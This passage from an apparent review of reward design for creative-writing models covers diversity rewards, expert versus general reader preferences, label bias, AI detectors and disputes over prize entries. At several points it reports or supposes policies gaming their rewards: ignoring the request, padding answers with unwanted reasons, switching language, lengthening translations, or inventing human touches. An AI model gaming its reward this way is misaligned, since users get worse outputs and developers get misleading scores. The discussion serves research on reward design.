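| DivPO | 4.34 | 54.4% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 68.8% | 905 |

DivPO kept most of the original variety but gained less in quality than ordinary GRPO. DARLING did best on every measure, and its stories scored particularly well for originality and avoiding clichés. The diversity result is less independent than it appears, because the benchmark's classifier and DARLING's were trained on the same human labels. The quality results also call for some caution, because Liu and colleagues' policies reached the top of the same Arena-Hard section with texts that ignored the request.

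DARLING also compares texts only within a group written for one prompt. It would not penalize a policy that learned four different lighthouse plots and used them for every request about the sea, or two companies' models that learned the same four plots.

Developers can also try to preserve variety before reinforcement learning begins. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses instruction tuning to teach a model to switch into passages closer to a base model's freer writing. Annotators rated the results more creative than those of ordinary trained models in 70.3% of cases, which suggests that instruction tuning doesn't have to make writing more uniform. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, by continuing a base model's pretraining on varied creative texts.

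### Different words, same story

How well a diversity reward works depends on how it defines "different". Meta's team replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other text in the group. The model had a slightly higher Arena-Hard win rate than DARLING, at 71.9%, but gave only 3.59 different answers per request. It had learned to vary its wording more than its ideas. In mathematics, a model trained with this reward often earned it by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

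The classifier can also be fooled. In one test, the user asked where to shop for a leather wallet and requested a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each time with a long, unwanted explanation. The team counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. If the classifier does the same, the model can easily raise its reward by adding reasons.

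Stopping a model from repeating one thing can lead it to repeat another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tested ways to stop models from reusing the same character names. With one method, Gemma 3 27B's most common names were Hemlock (44 occurrences) and Fitzwilliam (36).

Literary translation offers some protection, because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source. *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör, 2026) describes training Qwen3-14B to translate books between English and either Turkish or German. One of the two diversity rewards measures how much a translation adds to the variety of its group. Suppose four translations of a sentence contain 40 two-word sequences, 24 of them different, a ratio of 0.60. If removing one translation leaves 16 different sequences out of 30, the ratio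 falls to 0.53. That translation contributes about 0.067, which the formula multiplies by 5 and adds to 0.5, for a reward of 0.83. The other diversity reward penalizes a translation for overlapping with the rest of the group.

In early runs, the policy raised its diversity reward by writing much longer translations, which contain more distinct sequences. The researchers added a penalty based on the length of the human translation, with a weight of 0.1, against 0.2 for diversity and 0.7 for two measures of closeness to the human version. At those weights, doubling the length lowers the reward by only about 0.07, which a 0.35 rise in the diversity score would offset, so much of the pressure against padding has to come from the closeness measures.

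Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör report that the trained models translate more accurately and use a richer vocabulary, approaching GPT-5.2. They used automatic measures and tested one translation per sentence, generated by always taking the model's most probable next word. The tests therefore show a wider vocabulary across a book, but not whether the model would translate the same sentence in different ways.

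## When expert and ordinary readers disagree

A developer who wants a reward to follow human taste has to decide whose taste, and the choice can reverse which passages are rewarded. In an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers mostly rejected machine-written passages that general readers slightly preferred to human ones.

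### Fifty authors in 450 words

The team recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions.

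The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from its description. They left out the excerpts that the imitations were based on. This training used no reward or judge, so the only standard was the author's own writing.

Readers compared a human passage with a machine-written one without knowing which was which. For quality, they picked the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation. Three of the trained writers judged each pair, as did about 20 of the 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. The writers never judged their own work. Readers compared the models only with skilled imitators, not with the famous authors themselves, so a win doesn't show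 that a model writes as well as Han Kang, for example.

| Question and readers | AI chosen, prompted models | AI chosen, fine-tuned GPT-4o | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained writers | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Quality, general readers | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Style, trained writers | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Style, general readers | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

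Agreement again runs from 0 (chance) to 1. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, those odds are 58/42 (1.38) and 42/58 (0.72), and their ratio is about 1.9. The reported ratio of 1.87 therefore means a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, though it could be misread as a lead of almost two to one. The trained writers' ratio for the prompted models was 0.13, or about a 27% chance.

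The 58% is also less certain than the size of the study suggests. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the figure rests on 30 machine-written texts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The rise from 27% reflects more than fine-tuning, because the 27% covers three models and 50 authors, while the 58% covers one model and 30 authors. For those 30 authors, the share of readers choosing the AI passage for quality rose by a median of 13.4 percentage points after fine-tuning, and for six of them it didn't rise at all. But these per-author figures combine expert and general readers, and general readers cast at least 19 of every 22 votes.

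The trained writers' agreement of 0.67 means that two of them picked the same passage in roughly 84% of the fine-tuned pairs. They mostly agreed on which pairs the machine had won and which the person had won, so the 58% doesn't come from widespread indecision. Two general readers judging the quality of a prompted pair agreed only about 55% of the time, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected because general readers' tastes vary so much.

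### Clichés, or the recognition of a machine

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were much less likely to choose a passage with a higher detector score. General readers didn't penalize such passages.

The trained writers may just have disliked clichés, which the detector also picks up. The team estimates that cliché density explained 16.4% of the link between the detector's scores and the trained writers' choices, and that three measured features together explained 25.4%. Most of the link is unexplained. The writers may have noticed subtler faults, or recognized machine prose and marked it down for that reason. Hiding the labels can't rule out the second possibility if the writers could tell from the prose that a machine wrote it.

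A reward model trained on these early choices might learn mainly to detect AI prose, which is also a danger with RL-XAR's rubrics. It would then be little help in judging passages like the fine-tuned ones, which had lost most of the usual signs of AI writing.

### Two groups, two rewards

Suppose a developer trained a separate reward model on each group's quality choices between the prompted and human passages. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the general readers' model would score the average AI passage about 0.3 points above the human one, and the trained writers' model would score it about 1.0 point below. A policy trained with the first model would tend to exaggerate whatever general readers liked in the AI prose, while one trained with the second would tend to avoid it. This is an inference, because the team didn't train a policy on either set of choices.

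Counting every vote equally doesn't resolve the conflict. Nineteen general readers and three trained writers judged each prompted pair, so an equal count gives the AI passage about 53% of the votes. The trained writers' strong objection is barely visible in that total, and a developer who saw only the total would conclude that readers had no clear preference.

General readers' votes are also noisy. If 57% of general readers would choose one of two passages, the majority of a 19-reader panel would still choose the other about one time in four.

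### What short passages leave out

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages to isolate voice and style, and because the models available at the time couldn't sustain a long narrative. That is reasonable for a test of imitation. But the instructions already specified what happened in each passage, and 450 words are too few for a dropped subplot or a disappointing ending.

Most of the other blind tests also use short texts. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran a quiz with stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by established novelists including Robin Hobb. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. Lawrence thinks human writers would win every time with 20,000-word novellas, but he couldn't have found enough readers, or enough authors with the time, to test it.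 In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

A reward built on such comparisons could reasonably train a model to write a paragraph. Using it to train a model to write novels assumes that readers who like one page will like the next 300, which none of these tests measured.

### What readers believe about the author

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one story, written either by a person or by ChatGPT. They told half the participants that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually had. Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human.

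The version of the study published in 2026 had 1,682 participants and six stories, three by AI and three by humans, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the AI stories' lead at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, and the benefit of apparent human authorship at 3%. Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026) reports Weisberg's suggestion that the AI stories were easier to read. If so, a reward built from these ratings would partly reward ease of reading.

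Six stories are too few to represent human or AI fiction, however many people read them. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 200 stories, half by students and half by ChatGPT, and their 380 readers were less absorbed by the ChatGPT stories. The researchers found no difference in novelty or enjoyment.

The effect of the label has much broader support. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated the same creative text lower when they believed AI had produced it. But people's behavior may not match their ratings. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants said they preferred human stories but spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI as on one labeled as human.

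Whether this bias distorts a reward depends on how developers collect the ratings. If raters know that a model wrote every story, they may take half a point off each one, and an equal deduction makes no difference under GRPO. If raters instead compare labeled human and AI stories, a reward model may learn to penalize any feature that distinguishes machine prose, whether good or bad.

Without labels, raters may guess who wrote each story, and those that seem human could get higher ratings. A policy might then learn to add an invented childhood memory or a deliberate imperfection. People's guesses are unreliable enough to make this possible. When Sears and Weisberg asked 905 other people to tell a human story from an AI one, about 40% were right in one test and 52% in another. People who reported more experience with AI did better, but those who reported more with fiction did not.

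### Prize juries and detectors

Literary juries are experts who read whole stories, usually without any label, and several had to defend their choices in 2026. One story beat more than 7,800 rivals to become a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). The judges called its language "precise yet richly evocative". Readers then pointed to stock AI constructions, and Pangram classed the whole text as machine-written. The writer denied using AI, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. The magazine that published the story asked Claude for its opinion, which was mixed, according to NDTV's *The Curious Case Of An Award-Winning Story That Is Likely AI-Written*.

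In October, *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged that year's Caine Prize-winning story. According to Fleming's *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*, the organizers then interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent investigator analyzed the metadata of the drafts. They found no evidence of AI use and upheld the award. Mutsaka (2026) adds in *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Author of AI Writing Allegations* that future shortlisted writers will have to make a declaration about AI.

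A detector's result alone shouldn't settle such a case. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages in the author-imitation experiment, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human texts would do the same about one time in 20. Among 7,800 human entries, that error rate would put about 156 innocent writers under suspicion. The 150 passages also came from writers living in the United States, so they are little evidence of how Pangram handles other varieties of English. Fleming notes the concern that accusations fall mainly on non-white writers. Passing the detector is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since Pangram missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models.

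A jury can tell which story it admires most, but it needs drafts and interviews to find out who wrote it. Some juries don't need to ask, because their prizes permit AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that one such prize, in Japan, counted 491 of its 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in its general division had used AI in some way, one apparently only to name a fictional disease.

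The disputes are a practical problem for methods that use published stories as their standard, because a collection of recent prizewinners may include machine-written text. These methods would then reward a model's habits as if they were human. Older books avoid this problem, but they reflect an older standard of writing.

### What a human anchor has to specify

"Human preference" is too vague a description of what a reward measures, because trained writers and general readers disagreed about the same passages. The description should also say who made the choices. Neither group is simply wrong, since general readers' choices are a better guide for a greeting card company than for a literary magazine.

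It should also give the length of the texts, since a choice between two pages isn't evidence about a novel, and say whether readers knew or could guess who wrote them. Finally, it should include a date. The prompted models in the author-imitation experiment came out in 2024, and the trained writers' verdict changed once GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on an author's books. A reward model trained only on the earlier verdict would keep penalizing faults the policy no longer had and would miss any new ones.

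The four main sources of human judgment have different weaknesses:

| Source | Cost | Likely bias | What a policy could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' votes | Low where a site already collects them; about $15 an hour for recruited readers | Easy reading; the taste of one forum | Twists, jokes, polish |
| Experts' choices | $7.50 per quality comparison in the author-imitation experiment | The taste of a small group with similar training | Removing signs of AI without improving the story |
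| Professional edits | A writer's time on every paragraph | Faults that an editor can fix within a paragraph | Clean sentences around a dull plot |
| Published books | The price of the books, plus legal risk | What publishers and juries have already approved | An author's quirks; stock literary manner |

The last column is partly inference, because nobody has trained the same policy on all four. Votes are the cheapest to collect in bulk, but they are probably also the easiest to game, because they don't show what in a text caused the reaction. Edits are more specific, but the reward model trained on them did badly on whole stories.

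Books can supply a lot of good prose cheaply. Fine-tuning on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, not counting the editing needed to make the output publishable as a book. Legal costs could be far higher, and Chakrabarty and colleagues themselves argue that copyright law shouldn't excuse fine-tuning a model on an author's books to imitate them. The text of a book also doesn't change in response to what a policy has just written.

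Experts can judge some of the texts produced in training, but having them judge all of them would be too expensive. At $7.50 each, expert comparisons for the more than five million texts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would cost about $40 million. A thousand comparisons would cost $7,500, which a developer could afford several times during a training run. Zhang and colleagues argue that mistakes about the best texts do the most damage. If they are right, it makes sense to have experts compare pairs of the policy's highest-scoring stories and leave the weaker ones to general readers or a model.
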